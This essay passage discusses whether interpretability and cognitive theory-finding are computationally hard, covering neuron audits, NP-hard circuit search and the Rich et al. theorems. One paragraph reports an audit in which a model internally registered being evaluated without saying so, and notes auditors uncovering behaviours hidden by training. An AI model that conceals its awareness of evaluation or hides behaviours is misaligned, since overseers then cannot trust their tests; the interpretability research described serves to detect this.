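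Some recent work suggests that trained networks are unusually easy to interpret. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model whose neurons can each fire in a positive or a negative direction. In roughly 90% of the directions examined, the neuron had one main function. In another 7% it had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of neurons in a language model as interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer network designs.

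Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise conclude that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe. In one of their tests, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Adolfi and colleagues recommended looking for this kind of structure, but in 2025 they thought the available evidence was against helpful structure in real networks. These findings are a reason to reconsider that view.

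But clear neurons alone don't make circuits easy to find. Every neuron in the network of friends stands for one person or one friendship, yet finding the network's smallest circuit is still NP-hard. Sparsity makes exhaustive search possible only when it is extreme. If 8% of a thousand neurons matter for an input, they have 2⁸⁰ subsets, and a computer checking a billion per second would need 38 million years to go through them. To show that circuits in legible networks are easy to find, someone would have to identify a small parameter that these networks share and an algorithm that exploits it.

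The range of inputs also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to this work, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers wanted to understand networks partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in untested situations. That aim is closer to the global problem than to the local one, because a description of a neuron that fits ordinary text may not cover the rare input that triggers harmful behaviour.

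A partial understanding is enough for many practical purposes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked out neurons that respond to harmful text and used them as detectors. The detectors generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The task resembles the tractable question of which neurons respond to one group of inputs and not to another. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in models.

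*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model's internal activity in words instead of tracing circuits. The researchers train one copy of the model to write the descriptions and another to reconstruct the activity from them. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as an evaluation but its output didn't mention this. A description can help an auditor without explaining how the network computes anything, and the researchers check important findings with other methods.

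Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic over the previous year. The team there had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but it now prioritizes work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

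Lindsey gives practical reasons for this. Developers need to investigate incidents where models misbehaved, and they worry that a model's written reasoning will reveal less and less of its thinking. These reasons are not evidence for or against the hardness results, because a team can set aside even a tractable task when other work is more urgent.

### From a circuit to an explanation

Even a perfect method for finding circuits wouldn't fully explain how a network produces a behaviour. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) criticise studies that locate the components behind a behaviour and treat this as an explanation. In one case, researchers located factual knowledge in the middle layers of a GPT model. A later study found that changing those layers didn't edit the facts as effectively as expected.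 Vilas and colleagues suggest that the researchers had misunderstood what the layers do, because nobody had worked out the steps by which the model recalls a fact.

Neuroscientists have had the same experience. Large projects to map the brain's connections raised hopes that detailed maps would show how the brain produces its abilities, but one neuroscientist concluded that the projects had "overpromised and underdelivered". Researchers had also long known which brain regions contribute to understanding speech. According to Vilas and colleagues, researchers began to understand what each region does only after proposing specific computational steps it might carry out.

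### Theories of the mind from perfect data

Psychologists usually have to infer those steps from behaviour, and they often blame their difficulties on poor data. With complete, error-free data, it seems that finding the right theory should be straightforward. Patricia Rich, Ronald de Haan, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij tested this belief in their 2021 paper *How Hard is Cognitive Science?* The essay *Intractability in Cognitive Science* describes their results.

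Their proof, like the one about Dr Ingenia, concerns a fictional researcher in ideal conditions. Dr Conjectura has complete, error-free data on how a system behaves in various situations, and knows which kinds of process could produce that behaviour, all of which run in polynomial time. Dr Conjectura also has a language for writing theories that makes it easy to work out what each one predicts. The task is to find a theory that fits the data and is no longer than some limit, K.

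Rich, de Haan, Wareham and van Rooij proved four theorems about theories that state which behaviour occurs in each situation, and four matching ones about theories that also give the steps:

1. Without a limit on length, the task is uncomputable for some languages, which means that no algorithm can solve it in every case, however long it runs.
2. With a limit, the task is always computable.
3. With a limit, it is nevertheless NP-hard for some languages.
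4. Checking whether a given theory fits is always tractable.

The limit on length makes the task computable because there are only finitely many theories up to a given length, and Dr Conjectura can try them all. Without the limit, a search through longer and longer theories will eventually find one that fits, if one exists. If none exists, the search may never reach a point where it can safely stop.

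An example shows how the third theorem can be true. Suppose a theory says whether each of n hidden switches in the mind is on or off. Each observed response is possible only if at least one of three particular switches is in the right position. One response may require, for instance, that switch 1 is on, switch 4 is off or switch 7 is on. Each observation is then a clause of a logical formula, and finding a theory that fits them all is 3-SAT, but anyone can check a proposed theory by going through the observations one by one.

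The theorem rules out only a fast procedure that works for every language and every set of data. If each observation involved only two switches, for example, a fast method could find the settings. Researchers in other sciences often fit theories of a restricted form, such as a straight line through a set of points, which is easy. The theorem doesn't show that the theories psychologists actually consider belong to a hard case. Guerzhoy raised much the same objection to the Ingenia theorem.

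On the other hand, the ideal conditions make the task easier than real research. Dr Conjectura only has to find a theory that fits the data, which many false theories may do, whereas real psychologists want the true one. Their data also contain errors, and they don't know in advance which kinds of process are possible. The theorems therefore refute the belief they were meant to test, that good data alone would make the work straightforward in general.

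The essay concludes that the results are "a major impediment to mechanism", the view that the mind is a kind of machine, but this doesn't follow. The theorems assume that the system under study is a fast machine, and show that somebody else may find it hard to work out how it runs. Similarly, a cipher can be infeasible to break even though a simple device produces it. The essay also argues from the "astronomical search spaces" of possible theories, which is the same mistake researchers made about segmentation.

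### Mapping the brain to behaviour

Brain measurements are a second source of evidence. Ozkirli, Herzog and Jastrzębowska (2025), in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping*, consider attempts to match descriptions of behaviour with descriptions of neural activity. For example, psychologists can plot how bright a patch of light looks as its physical contrast increases, and neuroscientists can plot how a neural circuit's output changes with the same contrast. The two curves ought to correspond. Ozkirli and colleagues write that neuroscientists have looked for such correspondences for nearly two centuries but that robust ones are rare.

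They discuss methodological and conceptual problems that could explain the lack of robust mappings between brain activity and behaviour. They add that complexity barriers may limit the mapping, in which case reducing behaviour to brain activity "may be impossible". Such a barrier would make the mapping infeasible to find, but the mapping could still exist. The lack of robust mappings also doesn't show that a complexity barrier is the cause, because noisy measurements or badly chosen concepts, which researchers can sometimes fix, would have the same effect.

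In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) try to separate the practical obstacles to finding out how neural circuits work from the computational ones. They assume that researchers have overcome the practical obstacles, and prove that the task remains intractable and can't be approximated. If so, better instruments can't remove the worst-case difficulty in either a brain or an artificial network.

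Adolfi and colleagues conclude from their results that insights inside a trained network could be just as hard to discover as insights about the mind. But two NP-hard problems can differ greatly in how hard they are in practice. Finding a quasi-minimal circuit in a million neurons takes about 20 tests. In an artificial network, each test consists of switching off a chosen set of neurons and running the network again, which takes moments. In a living brain, nobody can do this for an arbitrary set of neurons even once. Lindsay and Bau were therefore right that experiments on artificial networks are easier, but the theorems contradict the further inference that explanations are then easy to find.

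### Theorists under the same limits

Scientists are physical systems with limited time, so if nobody can build a fast general method for finding theories, scientists don't have one either. Dividing an exhaustive search among many researchers helps little, just as parallel neurons help little with exhaustive search in vision. Each added switch doubles the number of combinations to test, so a million researchers could handle only about 20 more switches than one. The same limit applies to AI systems that run many experiments.

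Yet scientists do find good theories. The fourth theorem helps to explain how, because once somebody reaches a theory by luck, analogy or a guess, it is easy to check against the data. Rich, de Haan, Wareham and van Rooij call for a variety of methods and theoretical frameworks, which the essay compares to a search in which different groups explore different regions. Variety is valuable, largely regardless of the number of searchers, because groups that start from different assumptions are solving different restricted versions of the problem, some of which may be easy.

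The tractable cognition thesis is one such assumption, but it isn't enough, because the task is still NP-hard even though Dr Conjectura already knows that the system runs in polynomial time. Van Rooij uses the thesis to rule out theories that have already been proposed, but it doesn't provide a fast way to propose better ones. To find assumptions that would, theorists could analyse their own task as they analysed analogy, looking for features of theories and data that make the search tractable when those features are small.
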